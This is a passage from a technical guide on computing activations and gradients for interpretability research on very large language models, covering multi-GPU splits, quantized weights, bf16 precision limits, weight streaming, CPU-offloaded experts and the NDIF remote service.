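| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5, FP8 | 745 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 billion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 min 26 s |

Kimi K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma but took only 2.3 times as long, using eight times as many GPUs. All the models except Gemma are mixtures of experts, so a dense model like Llama 405B would probably take longer than a mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

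In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model with one GPU, the plugin was 8 times as fast as Transformers and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, and about 20% slower than vLLM without capture. The developers had tuned it on the test cluster. It was 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version at the time, but a development version of NNsight matched it on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

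The plugin works only with the residual stream, so it can't capture individual heads or neurons, and adding another kind of hook means editing its source code. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) introduces IBM's plugin, which takes a configuration file that specifies which internal states to capture. Its demonstrations include detecting prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) and steering. Neither plugin lets vLLM compute gradients.

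### Software that can compute gradients

Inference engines omit the backward pass because they don't need it, and many of their optimizations rule it out. They don't record a computation graph. Many of their fused operations have no gradient code, and their all-reduce calls may not either. They also reuse memory as soon as possible, overwriting values that a backward pass would need. Switching gradient tracking back on doesn't supply the missing gradient code or prevent the overwriting.

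Researchers who need gradients therefore use ordinary PyTorch models or training software. In the Hugging Face Transformers library, the simplest choice is to place whole layers on each GPU, since PyTorch can send gradients between GPUs. The library also supports tensor parallelism for many models.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) is PyTorch's other main option. Each GPU permanently stores a fraction of every layer's weights, collects the full layer just before using it, and discards the rest afterwards. The GPUs normally work on different prompts, so hooks read complete activations. However, FSDP on its own doesn't divide the activations of a single prompt. On eight H200s, each GPU would need 90 GB for the activations of its own 2,048-token prompt, but has only about 39 GB left after storing its share of Llama's weights. The prompt fits with activation checkpointing, which reduces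 the activations to 9.2 GB, while the collected layer takes at least 6.4 GB.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) used hooks with FSDP on Llama 3.1 405B, on 96 A100s with 40 GB each. For each of the 126 layers, the researchers trained a lens, a small network that translates the residual stream so that the model's output matrix can decode it. They ran only eight training steps, to show that the code worked at this size. Training a lens requires gradients through the lens and the output matrix, but not through Llama's layers, so the run doesn't test the 90 GB estimate. The hooks do nothing when activation checkpointing reruns the forward pass, which is safe for hooks that only read activations.

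Megatron-style trainers combine tensor, sequence, pipeline and expert parallelism with a backward pass. They run faster than FSDP on large models but take longer to support new ones. verl, a library for reinforcement learning with language models, compares the three training systems it can use:

| System | What it splits | Speed | Wait for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSDP | Weights and token positions | Medium for dense models, low for MoE | None |
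| VeOmni | Weights, token positions and experts | Medium | About a week |
| Megatron Core | Matrices, layers, experts and token positions | High | Weeks to a month |

Training software often requires backpropagation to start from a single loss, but attribution may need to start from a chosen vector inside the model. DeepSpeed, which also splits weights across GPUs, now supports this through PyTorch's `output.backward(grad)`, according to PyTorch's *Enhancing multimodal training and memory efficiency with DeepSpeed*.

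NNsight covers the most cases of any interpretability library. The package page for *nnsight* 0.8.4, released in November 2026, lists wrappers for Transformers and vLLM and shows how to request the gradient for any internal value. Computing gradients requires the Transformers wrapper or another ordinary PyTorch model. The same code can run on the public service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, which splits Llama 405B with tensor parallelism, runs the researcher's edits on every GPU and gathers the results. TransformerLens can spread a model's layers over several GPUs with its `n_devices` setting, which makes hooks easy to write but leaves most of the GPUs idle.

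### Choosing a split for the available hardware

On one node with NVLink, tensor parallelism is the best choice for long runs that only read or steer activations. vLLM-Lens is enough if the experiment needs only the residual stream. For gradients on a few hundred prompts, placing whole layers on each GPU is usually better. It uses about the same memory per GPU as sequence parallelism, the code is much simpler, and 300 prompts take about an hour. Larger attribution experiments justify setting up tensor and sequence parallelism.

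Setups with several nodes usually use tensor parallelism inside each node and pipeline parallelism between nodes, so that only the residual stream crosses the slower network. Computing gradients this way generally means using a Megatron-style trainer, and running one prompt at a time if the first node is short of memory. FSDP is easier to set up but sends far more data. With eight GPUs, each GPU must receive about 710 GB of Llama's weights for every forward pass, and again for the backward pass.

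Without fast links between machines, the only practical way to split the model is to place whole layers on each machine. On 10 Gb/s Ethernet, passing the residual stream to the next machine takes 54 milliseconds, while collecting the weights with FSDP would take nearly ten minutes per pass.

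## Backpropagating through quantized weights

If a model doesn't fit on the available GPUs, the researcher can store its weights in fewer bits. In a 4-bit format, Llama 3.1 405B shrinks from 812 GB to a little over 200 GB. Computing activation gradients through these weights takes only a few gigabytes of temporary memory. However, much of the software for low-bit models can't compute these gradients, and rounding the weights can change the features the researcher wants to study.

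### Unpacking one matrix at a time

A quantized matrix consists of low-bit codes and scale factors. Multiplying each code's value by its scale factor gives an ordinary matrix *Ŵ*, and the quantized layer computes **y** = *Ŵ***x**. The activation gradient is:

∂*s*/∂**x** = *Ŵ*ᵀ(∂*s*/∂**y**)

The backward pass uses the same matrix as the forward pass. It doesn't have to differentiate the rounding that produced *Ŵ*, because the rounding happened before the experiment and doesn't depend on **x**. The software can therefore unpack one matrix to bf16, multiply, discard the bf16 copy, and unpack the matrix again when the backward pass reaches it. Apart from ordinary bf16 rounding, this gives the exact gradient for the quantized model.

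The temporary memory depends on how much the software unpacks at once.

| Unpacked to bf16 at once | Total | Per GPU, split over eight |
|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward matrix of Llama 3.1 405B | 1.7 GB | 0.2 GB |
| One whole layer of Llama 3.1 405B | 6.4 GB | 0.8 GB |
| All 257 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer | 22.6 GB | 2.8 GB |
| All 896 routed experts in a Kimi K3 layer | 59.2 GB | 7.4 GB |

If each GPU holds whole layers, one GPU needs the full amount in the middle column. For K3, that would fill most of the memory a B300 has left after loading its share of the weights. A single K3 expert takes 66 MB, so unpacking 64 experts at a time reduces the peak to 4.2 GB.

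Simple PyTorch code doesn't achieve this saving. If a script unpacks a matrix and multiplies by it in the usual way, PyTorch keeps the bf16 copy for the backward pass. By the end of Llama's forward pass, these copies take up 803 GB. A custom function avoids this by saving only the packed version:

```python
class FrozenLinear(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, x, packed, scales):
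        ctx.save_for_backward(packed, scales)
        return x @ unpack(packed, scales).T

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, grad_y):
        packed, scales = ctx.saved_tensors
        return grad_y @ unpack(packed, scales), None, None
```

Here `unpack` is any function that converts the format to bf16, such as the one NVIDIA's *mxfp4_tensor* documents for MXFP4. Activation checkpointing also solves the problem if the unpacking happens inside the checkpointed layer. PyTorch then discards the bf16 copies after the forward pass and recreates them one layer at a time during the rerun, so the peak for Llama is 6.4 GB.

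Unpacking adds little time on a long prompt. An H200 can move 4.8 TB per second to and from its memory, so writing and rereading an eighth of Llama's unpacked weights takes about 0.04 seconds per pass, compared with 0.52 seconds for the computation on 2,048 tokens. Unpacking takes just as long for a 20-token prompt, so short prompts run more efficiently in batches.

### QLoRA and the 65-billion-parameter model

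*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) introduced this pattern for large language models. According to the paper, earlier quantization methods worked for inference but failed during training. QLoRA stores the frozen model in 4 bits, converts each matrix to bf16 for the forward and backward passes, and computes weight gradients only for LoRA's small added matrices. This reduced the memory for fine-tuning LLaMA 65B from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one GPU.

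Most of that saving came from freezing the weights, which attribution does anyway. The weights alone take about 130 GB in bf16, while the fine-tuned 4-bit model took 41 GB.

QLoRA's 4-bit format, NF4, has 16 possible values, spaced to suit a normal distribution because trained weights roughly follow one. Each block of 64 weights shares a scale factor. QLoRA also quantizes the scale factors, which reduces their storage from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight. At 4.127 bits per weight, Llama 405B's layers would take 207 GB, and leaving the vocabulary matrices in bf16 would add 8 GB. The stored activations stay in bf16, so they still take 90 GB, or 9 GB with a checkpoint at every layer.

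### Which formats support a backward pass

Most fast low-bit kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) are for serving models to users, which takes only forward passes. Such a kernel may multiply directly from the packed weights and have no code for computing the gradient.

Hugging Face's *Overview* shows which quantization methods in its Transformers library work with PEFT, its library for training small modules on top of a frozen model. This training sends gradients through the frozen layers, so PEFT support is good evidence that a method's backward pass works. Lack of support is weaker evidence that the backward pass fails.

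| Weight format | Software | Fine-tuning on frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| NF4, INT8 | bitsandbytes | Supported |
| INT4 | GPT-QModel, AWQ | Supported |
| FP8 | Fine-grained FP8, FBGEMM FP8 | Not supported |
| FP8 and others | compressed-tensors | Supported, with no breakdown by format |
| 4-bit and 8-bit formats | torchao | Left blank |
| MXFP4, NVFP4 | FP-Quant | Not supported |
| MXFP4 | Loader for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models | Not listed |

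For the last row, Hugging Face's *MXFP4* mentions the kernels only for the forward pass and limits support to the two GPT-OSS models. According to Hugging Face's *FP-Quant*, FP-Quant allows training if the user turns on pseudo-quantization, which imitates low-bit rounding without using the fast 4-bit hardware.

NF4 with bitsandbytes is the safest choice. Hugging Face's *Selecting a quantization method* recommends the library for QLoRA fine-tuning, and *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) used it to run integrated gradients on 4-bit and 8-bit models of up to 7 billion parameters. bitsandbytes converts ordinary linear layers while loading a bf16 model. If the model's code packs all the experts into one tensor, they may stay in bf16, so the researcher should check memory use after loading.

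Kimi K3 is harder to place in the table. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, its configuration file specifies the compressed-tensors library and a packed MXFP4 format for the experts. PEFT supports compressed-tensors, but that doesn't show that this format has a backward pass.

A researcher can check whether a quantized layer backpropagates correctly by marking its input as needing a gradient, running a backward pass, and comparing the input's gradient with *Ŵ*ᵀ(∂*s*/∂**y**), computed from an unpacked copy of the weights. The two should agree to within bf16 rounding.

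Software designed for low-bit training may pass such a test only with a loose tolerance. In AMD's *MXFP4 training for Flux models*, a guide to training image generators, the backward pass runs in MXFP4 or FP8, so the gradients are rounded too. That may be acceptable in training, but it adds error to attribution results.

### Loaders that unpack everything

Many tools work around missing kernels by converting the whole model to bf16 when they load it. NVIDIA recommends this in its fine-tuning recipe for GPT-OSS because it makes gradients more stable. The conversion works for a model with 120 billion parameters, which takes about 240 GB in bf16, but Kimi K3 would grow from 1.56 TB to 5.56 TB and need at least three nodes of eight B300s instead of one.

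The conversion can also happen automatically. According to a Hugging Face forum thread, *GPT-oss-20b*, Transformers uses the MXFP4 kernels only if the hardware supports them and otherwise falls back. Some users with A100s found that the loader had unpacked the model, and memory during loading became the limit.

### When the software also rounds activations

Some low-bit models round the activations as well as the weights, because the hardware multiplies fastest when both are in a low-bit format. This rounding happens during the forward pass, so the backward pass has to deal with it. For a fixed step size, the rounded value is:

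*Q*(h) = step × round(h ÷ step)

A tiny change in h normally leaves *Q*(h) unchanged, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere and would give every earlier layer a gradient of zero. Training software therefore uses a straight-through rule, which rounds in the forward pass but treats the derivative as 1 in the backward pass. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) describes this approach.

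The rule can be badly wrong for a single value. In the common FP8 format with three fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, so 20.3 rounds to 20. Patching in 20.9 has no effect, because it also rounds to 20, but the rule predicts a change of 0.6. Patching in 21.1 changes the rounded value by 2, but the rule predicts 0.8. Over many values these errors partly cancel.

The errors are larger with fewer bits. According to *JustQuant* (2026), backpropagating through 4-bit activations makes gradients biased and noisy. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) ran attribution patching with the straight-through rule on models with 4-bit activations. The estimates for individual heads added up to more than the measured total effect, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu used them only to rank heads and took every reported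 effect from exact patching. They also checked that attribution patching and exact patching agreed for a small change with one layer quantized.

Quantizing only the weights, as NF4 in bitsandbytes does, avoids the problem. The library's 8-bit method also rounds most activations to 8 bits before multiplying, so its gradients depend on the straight-through rule.

### Does the quantized model still work like the original?

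A gradient that is correct for the quantized model can still be a poor guide to the original model. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that quantization preserves steering vectors well, but individual features and circuits less reliably.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied sparse autoencoders trained on the original Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to both the original and the quantized activations on the same text. A feature "survived" if the correlation between its two sets of activations was above 0.9.

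| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M features surviving | Gemma-2-2B features surviving | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's prediction of ordinary text improved slightly, but almost a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. Good perplexity is therefore not enough to show that earlier findings still hold after quantization. Features with high peak activations were much more likely to stay above the threshold. At 6 bits, 92% of Gemma's features in the top quarter by peak activation did so, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

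The 4-bit figures are probably too pessimistic for the formats researchers use. Duan used one scale factor for each output of a matrix, which covers thousands of weights, whereas NF4 uses one for every 64. A 46% rise in perplexity is also far more than people would accept in a published 4-bit model.

Steering vectors change less under quantization, perhaps because they average over many prompts. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed them separately at each precision for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4. When Bhandari and Wade adjusted the steering strength to change sentiment by the same amount at each precision, steering reduced accuracy on maths problems about as much at 8 bits as at 16, while the NF4 result was inconclusive. Quantization alone sometimes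 did more harm than steering. Mistral 7B's score on those problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% in NF4 before any steering.

*One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested whether steering maps, which push different activations in different directions, need to be refitted after a model is quantized. Maps fitted on the full-precision model worked about as well as maps fitted on the quantized one. The maps removed 88% to 92% of the model's toxicity at both 8 and 4 bits.

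Circuit discovery gave the worst result. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an automated method that patches one connection at a time in GPT-2 and drops those with little effect. They scored how well the method recovered a known circuit, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Rounding all weights and activations to 8 bits lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.53. Keeping the attention head under test in fp32, with the other heads in FP8 and the rest of the model in bf16, raised the score to 0.96.

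The circuit was therefore probably still there, but the rounding hid the small differences that the method measures. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because the improved version also left everything outside the attention heads in bf16. Either way, the result is more a warning about low-bit activations than about low-bit weights.

There is less evidence on how quantization affects gradient attribution. Singh and Sajjad counted the neurons with the largest integrated-gradient scores in three layers of each model. Mistral 7B had 1,487 such neurons at 16 bits, 1,479 at 8 bits and 1,113 at 4 bits, while Phi-2 had 966, 1,154 and 1,104. The same count could come from different neurons, so these results provide little evidence about whether a circuit would stay the same. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the attributions themselves, but for image classifiers.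 After 4-bit quantization, maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient method, had a correlation with the originals of 0.975 for DenseNet-161 but only 0.593 for EfficientNet-B0.

None of these studies covers a model above 100 billion parameters. Larger models may tolerate rounding better. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the residual stream at one layer to 3 bits, Qwen2.5-32B still copied repeated text with 98% accuracy, while accuracy had already collapsed in the four smaller models in their main tests. Copying is a simple skill, however, and in their broader tests, 4-bit activations mainly impaired recall of rare facts. Accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10% to 23%, while perplexity rose by only 6% to 16%.

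When memory is limited, the alternative to a large quantized model is often a smaller one in bf16. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) slightly favours the larger model, whose written explanations of its own answers were more often faithful. For work on internals, the safest approach is to fit probes and autoencoders on the quantized model and describe the findings as facts about it. A claim about the unquantized model needs at least a few exact patches in bf16, even if those runs are slow.

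### Models with no higher-precision original

Kimi K3 has no higher-precision original to compare with, because Moonshot AI ran the experts with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs throughout fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This kind of training normally keeps more precise copies of the weights for the optimizer to update, but the model never computed its answers with them.

Unpacking K3's experts to bf16 gives exactly the same weights, since bf16 can represent every MXFP4 number. Converting K3 to another format, such as NVFP4, creates an approximation of the published MXFP4 model.

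K3 run with bf16 activations differs slightly from the model that Moonshot AI trained, but its gradients are exact for the function that runs, so it is usually the better choice for attribution. Comparing the two versions' outputs on the experiment's prompts shows whether the difference matters.

### Small differences in bf16

Even with unquantized weights, rounding can distort attribution, because the method depends on the difference between two activations that may be nearly equal. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Suppose one entry of the residual stream should differ by 0.02 between the two prompts:

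| Main prompt | Donor prompt | Stored in bf16 | Stored difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.03 | 20.05 | 20 and 20 | 0 |
| 20.05 | 20.07 | 20 and 20.125 | 0.125 |

The difference disappears in the first row and is six times too large in the second. Converting the values to fp32 inside the hook doesn't help, because the model has already rounded them. A hook on the output of a single head or block often works better, because those values are usually smaller, and near 0.2 the gap between bf16 numbers is only 0.001.

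The same steps of 0.125 affect the score if the logits are around 20, so a patch with a small effect may appear to do nothing. Converting the final token's vector and the two relevant rows of the output matrix to fp32 before multiplying them fixes this.

Running totals need fp32 too. Adding 0.5 a thousand times in bf16 gives 128 instead of 500, because bf16 numbers from 128 upward are at least 1 apart and each further addition rounds back down to 128. PyTorch's sum function uses fp32 internally, but a loop that adds each prompt's scores to a bf16 tensor has this problem.

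| Keep in fp32 | Memory for Llama 405B at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|
| The two output rows that give the score | 0.13 MB |
| Running totals, one per layer and token | 1 MB |
| Differences, gradients and their products | Up to 0.7 GB, for one layer at a time |
| The residual stream and its gradient | 8.5 GB extra with a checkpoint at every layer, 16.9 GB without |

The first three add so little overhead that they should be standard. An fp32 residual stream is worth trying when the differences are tiny compared with the activations. It would preserve the 0.02 in the example and stop the backward pass from rounding the gradient each time a block adds to it. The weight matrices can stay in bf16 or 4 bits, because each block can convert its input to bf16 before multiplying.

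For the calculations that stay in 16 bits, bf16 is safer than fp16 because fp16 can't represent anything between zero and 6 × 10⁻⁸ and may round small gradients to zero. Running the same prompt alone and in a batch gives a rough estimate of the remaining error, since the GPU may add the numbers in a different order. Attribution scores smaller than the difference between the two runs can't be distinguished from rounding noise.

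## Running a model larger than the available GPU memory

Even in a 4-bit format, Llama 3.1 405B takes more than 200 GB, which exceeds the 141 GB on an H200. A researcher with one such GPU can still run the model and backpropagate through it by keeping the weights in CPU memory and copying one layer at a time to the GPU. For Llama in bf16, this takes about 15 seconds per pass. A mixture-of-experts model can instead run attention on the GPU and the experts on the CPU. Researchers can also run experiments on large models hosted by a free public service.

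### Streaming the weights

While the GPU computes one layer, the program copies the next layer's weights into a second buffer. The GPU then has to hold only two layers of weights at a time, or 12.7 GB for Llama. But every pass moves the whole model across the link between CPU and GPU:

**time per pass = weight bytes ÷ link speed**

Copying Llama's 812 GB of weights to the GPU takes 14.8 seconds at a realistic PCIe Gen5 speed of 55 GB/s. Attribution needs the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, so the transfers take about 30 seconds in total. This assumes an activation checkpoint at every layer, so that during the backward pass the program can load each layer's weights once and use them to both rerun and differentiate the layer.

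| Weights | PCIe Gen4, 26 GB/s | PCIe Gen5, 55 GB/s | Fast disk, 5 to 14 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, bf16 | 31 s | 15 s | 58 to 162 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B, NVFP4 | 9 s | 4 s | 16 to 46 s |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 26 s | 12 s | 48 to 134 s |
| Kimi K3, as published | 60 s | 28 s | 111 to 312 s |

The Gen4 and disk speeds come from *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that trains models this way. On one H200 with 1.5 TB of CPU memory, the system trained GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model. The largest dense model tested had 72 billion parameters.

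*Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026), an earlier paper on the same approach, puts the minimum CPU memory for training at 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.44 TB for 120 billion parameters. Attribution needs only the frozen weights, so a machine with that much memory could easily hold Llama 405B in bf16, which takes 810 GB.

### A backward pass without a global graph

Streaming would save no GPU memory in ordinary PyTorch code, because the computation graph would keep every streamed layer on the GPU, as it does with unpacked low-bit weights. MegaTrain differentiates one layer at a time instead of building a graph for the whole model. It keeps reusable layer code on the GPU and attaches each layer's weights as they arrive. In one test, the GPU memory allocated for the model stayed at 3.83 GB as the depth grew from 28 to 180 layers.

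An attribution experiment can do the same by writing activation checkpointing as a short loop, which runs after a forward pass without gradient tracking:

```python
g = score_gradient                    # at the last layer's output
for i in reversed(range(n_layers)):
    layer = load_to_gpu(i)            # frozen weights
    h = saved_inputs[i].to("cuda").requires_grad_()
    out = layer(h)                    # must repeat any edits
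    g, = torch.autograd.grad(out, h, g)
    d = donor[i].to("cuda").float() - h.detach().float()
    scores[i] = (d * g.float()).sum(-1).cpu()
    del layer, out
```

For full speed, `load_to_gpu` should fetch the next layer while the GPU computes the current one. MegaTrain's training speed fell by 31% when Yuan and colleagues turned off this overlap. Kimi K3 needs a longer loop because its layers also read the outputs of earlier layer groups and send gradients back to them.

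If the experiment differentiates ten scores, the program can send all ten gradients through a layer before releasing that layer, so the extra scores add computation but no transfers.

### Spreading the transfer over several prompts

The weights cross the link once per pass, however many prompts the GPU processes. With enough tokens, computing a layer takes as long as fetching the next one, and the transfer costs no extra time. For a dense model, that happens at:

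**tokens = operations per second × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × link speed)**

At 400 trillion operations per second, Llama in bf16 needs about 7,300 tokens, or about three and a half prompts of 2,048 tokens. The next table assumes that overlap is perfect and that every layer's input is saved.

| Prompts in the batch | Forward only, per prompt | Forward and backward, per prompt | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
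| 1 | 14.8 s | 29.5 s | 22 GB |
| 2 | 7.4 s | 15.7 s | 31 GB |
| 4 | 4.2 s | 12.5 s | 49 GB |
| 8 | 4.2 s | 12.5 s | 86 GB |

With more than four prompts, the GPU's computing speed is the limit. The Transformers library's simple layout, which puts whole layers on each of eight GPUs, has the same limit because only one GPU computes at a time. One H200 with streamed weights can therefore process prompts as fast as eight H200s in that layout.

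Attribution suits streaming because all its prompts are known in advance. The donor prompt can run in the same forward pass as the main prompt, so a single pair still takes 30 seconds. Patching runs for different sites can also share a batch, and a thousand sites take about 70 minutes.

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches because a pass still moves nearly all the experts, while each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 needs about 66,000 tokens, or 32 prompts, for computation to take as long as the transfer.

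This method is poorly suited to generation because each new token depends on the one before, so the weights have to cross the link again for every token. At 15 seconds per token, a 500-token answer from Llama takes about two hours. Generating many answers at once raises total output, but each answer still takes as long.

### Keeping the experts on the CPU

KTransformers, a program from Tsinghua University and the company Approaching AI, keeps the routed experts in CPU memory and runs them on the CPU. The GPU holds the attention blocks, the shared experts and, if there is room, the most frequently used routed experts. Only activations move between the CPU and GPU, which for DeepSeek-V3 means 14 KB per token in each direction at every layer.

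Running the routed experts on the CPU makes generation practical, because the CPU reads only the 8 that a token needs, directly from its own memory. In early 2025, KVCache-AI's *KTransformers* documentation listed up to 16 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on a single 24 GB GPU. The method doesn't suit Llama, which uses every weight for every token.

The same design supports a backward pass. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes how PyTorch treats each set of experts as one operation with its own gradient code. The GPU sends the gradient for the experts' output to the CPU. The CPU multiplies it by the transposed expert weights, using saved intermediate values, and returns the gradient for the experts' input. PyTorch then continues through the attention block on the GPU.

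The developers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 with LoRA on this setup:

| | DeepSeek-V3 671B |
|---|---|
| GPUs | Two RTX 4090s with 48 GB each |
| CPU | Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C |
| Peak GPU memory, both cards | 70 GB |
| CPU memory | 1.2 to 1.3 TB |
| Sequence length | 512 tokens |
| Time for 16 sequences | 203 s |
| Speed | 40 tokens per second |

This is direct evidence that a backward pass through a 671-billion-parameter model can run on two workstation GPUs. At the same speed, a 2,048-token prompt would take about 51 seconds.

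The developers also say that two to four 24 GB cards are enough, but a 70 GB peak needs at least three. One bf16 copy of the routed experts takes 1.31 TB, and anyone repeating the experiment may need room for a second because the developers store transposed weights for the backward pass. Lengthening the prompt from 512 to 2,048 tokens would add about 18 GB of stored activations for attention and normalization, bringing the total close to the capacity of the two cards unless the software checkpoints those activations.

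### From fine-tuning to activation gradients

LoRA needs gradients at every attention block, so the fine-tuning software already computes the gradient for the residual stream on its way down the model. A researcher who wants to keep it would have to make a few changes:

- Replace the training loss with the chosen score, remove the LoRA matrices, and mark the token vectors as needing a gradient.
- Attach a hook to the residual stream that copies or scores each gradient as it arrives.
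- Extend the C++ code if the experiment concerns neurons inside the routed experts. PyTorch hooks can't reach those values, because the CPU code computes them inside one operation.
- Check that the expert operation returns a gradient for the router's mixing weights. Without it, the result leaves out part of each activation's effect.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 14-billion-parameter model, is a good test case because the software supports it and it also runs in ordinary PyTorch on one large GPU. The researcher can therefore compare the software's gradients with those from ordinary PyTorch.

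Interpretability work should also leave out expert deferral, which delays some experts' outputs to a later layer so that the CPU and GPU can work at the same time. According to *KTransformers* (2025), deferral raises throughput by up to 45% and lowers average accuracy by no more than 0.5%. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) also describes only slight changes in the model's behaviour. But a hook between the two layers would miss the delayed outputs, and layer-by-layer attribution would credit them to the wrong layer.

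### Running experiments on NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a public service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The researcher writes an experiment with NNsight and adds `remote=True`. NNsight records the operations as a graph, including where they read or change the model, and sends the graph to the server. The server runs these operations at the right points in the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher marked with `.save()`.

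NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among its models, and NDIF's *Get Started* adds DeepSeek-R1 models. An unofficial copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* from June 2026 lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. It marks the 8B and 70B Llama models as "hot", and Llama 405B and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". "Warm" presumably means the service loads the model on request. The H200 node can't hold both warm models at once, and Kimi K3 is too large for it.

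Use is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts it to researchers and educators with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator. Many people share one copy of each model, so the server blocks direct access to the weights and accepts only approved operations. Researchers can imitate a change to the weights by editing the activations those weights produce.

Sources disagree on whether NNsight supports gradients in remote runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to gradients as a feature and describe the move from local to remote runs as seamless. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a 2024 memo, includes example code that requests a gradient from a hosted model. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, warns that remote runs don't support gradients. The developers' account deserves more weight, but only a short trial run on the intended model can safely settle the question.

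Memory is another limit. If the H200 node runs Llama in bf16 with tensor parallelism alone, each GPU has about 39 GB left, and backpropagating through a 2,048-token prompt requires storing 26 GB per GPU. Without checkpointing, the node could therefore handle at most about 3,000 tokens, or fewer if it is also running other users' requests. DeepSeek-R1 fits on the node only in quantized form, which may not support a backward pass.

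With remote execution, waiting and downloading can take longer than the computation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that running remotely adds a roughly constant delay to activation patching, regardless of model size. They timed models of up to 66 billion parameters, so we can infer little from these results about gradients on Llama 405B. In their comparison with Petals, the connection ran at about 60 MB/s. At that speed, downloading Llama 405B's residual stream for one prompt takes more than two minutes, so it is better to compute the scores on the server and download only the scores, which total about 1 MB.

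*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of a European copy of the service with 16 researchers. Users also complained about slow downloads. The main server had eight 48 GB GPUs and handled requests in order of arrival. Its largest model had 70 billion parameters and used five of the GPUs. Models split across several GPUs occasionally crashed. The pilot shows that an institution can install the NDIF software on its own hardware, but it did not test the software's reliability above 100 billion parameters.

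### Renting a larger node

The simple alternative is to rent enough GPUs to hold the model. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3 on one node of eight H200s, and Vultr's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* gives a command that starts Llama in FP8 on eight B200s. That command starts vLLM, so it doesn't work for attribution. It also reserves 95% of GPU memory, which leaves about 9 GB per GPU for a hook's captures.

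The times in the next table are for a forward and a backward pass over 2,048 tokens. Only the KTransformers figure comes from a measured speed.

| Option | Equipment | Time per prompt | Freedom to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Llama 405B in bf16 | One H200, about 1 TB of CPU memory | 30 s alone, 12.5 s in batches | Complete, with a custom loop |
| DeepSeek-V3 with experts on the CPU | Two 48 GB GPUs, at least 1.3 TB of CPU memory | About 51 s | Complete except inside the routed experts |
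| Llama 405B on NDIF | Any computer with internet access | Unknown, plus waiting and download time | Approved operations, no changes to weights |
| Llama 405B in bf16 on a rented node | Eight H200s | 1 s with tensor parallelism, 8 s with whole layers on each GPU | Complete |

Streaming rarely saves money on rented GPUs. Batched streaming takes one GPU 12.5 seconds per prompt. Eight GPUs with tensor parallelism and checkpointing take 1.6 seconds, which is also 12.5 GPU-seconds. If the price is proportional to the number of GPUs, each prompt costs the same, but the full node finishes eight times sooner. The node can also store all the activations instead of rerunning layers, which cuts the cost by a third.

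For a lab that buys its hardware, though, adding CPU memory costs much less than buying GPUs. Yuan and colleagues put a fully equipped multi-GPU server at more than $510,000 and a single high-end GPU at about $60,000. CPU memory costs $5 to $12 per gigabyte according to *MegaTrain*, so adding a terabyte to a machine the lab already owns costs $5,000 to $12,000. With the extra memory, that machine could compute gradients for 300 prompts on Llama 405B in about an hour.

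## Complete memory budgets and how to check them by measurement

With FP8 weights, Llama 3.1 405B leaves about 29 GB free on each of eight H100s. That is enough to backpropagate through either 2,300 or 52,000 tokens, depending on how the software splits the model and whether it recomputes activations. A memory budget for the fullest GPU predicts the token limit, and a test on a few layers shows whether the software's memory use matches the formulas.

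### The order of decisions

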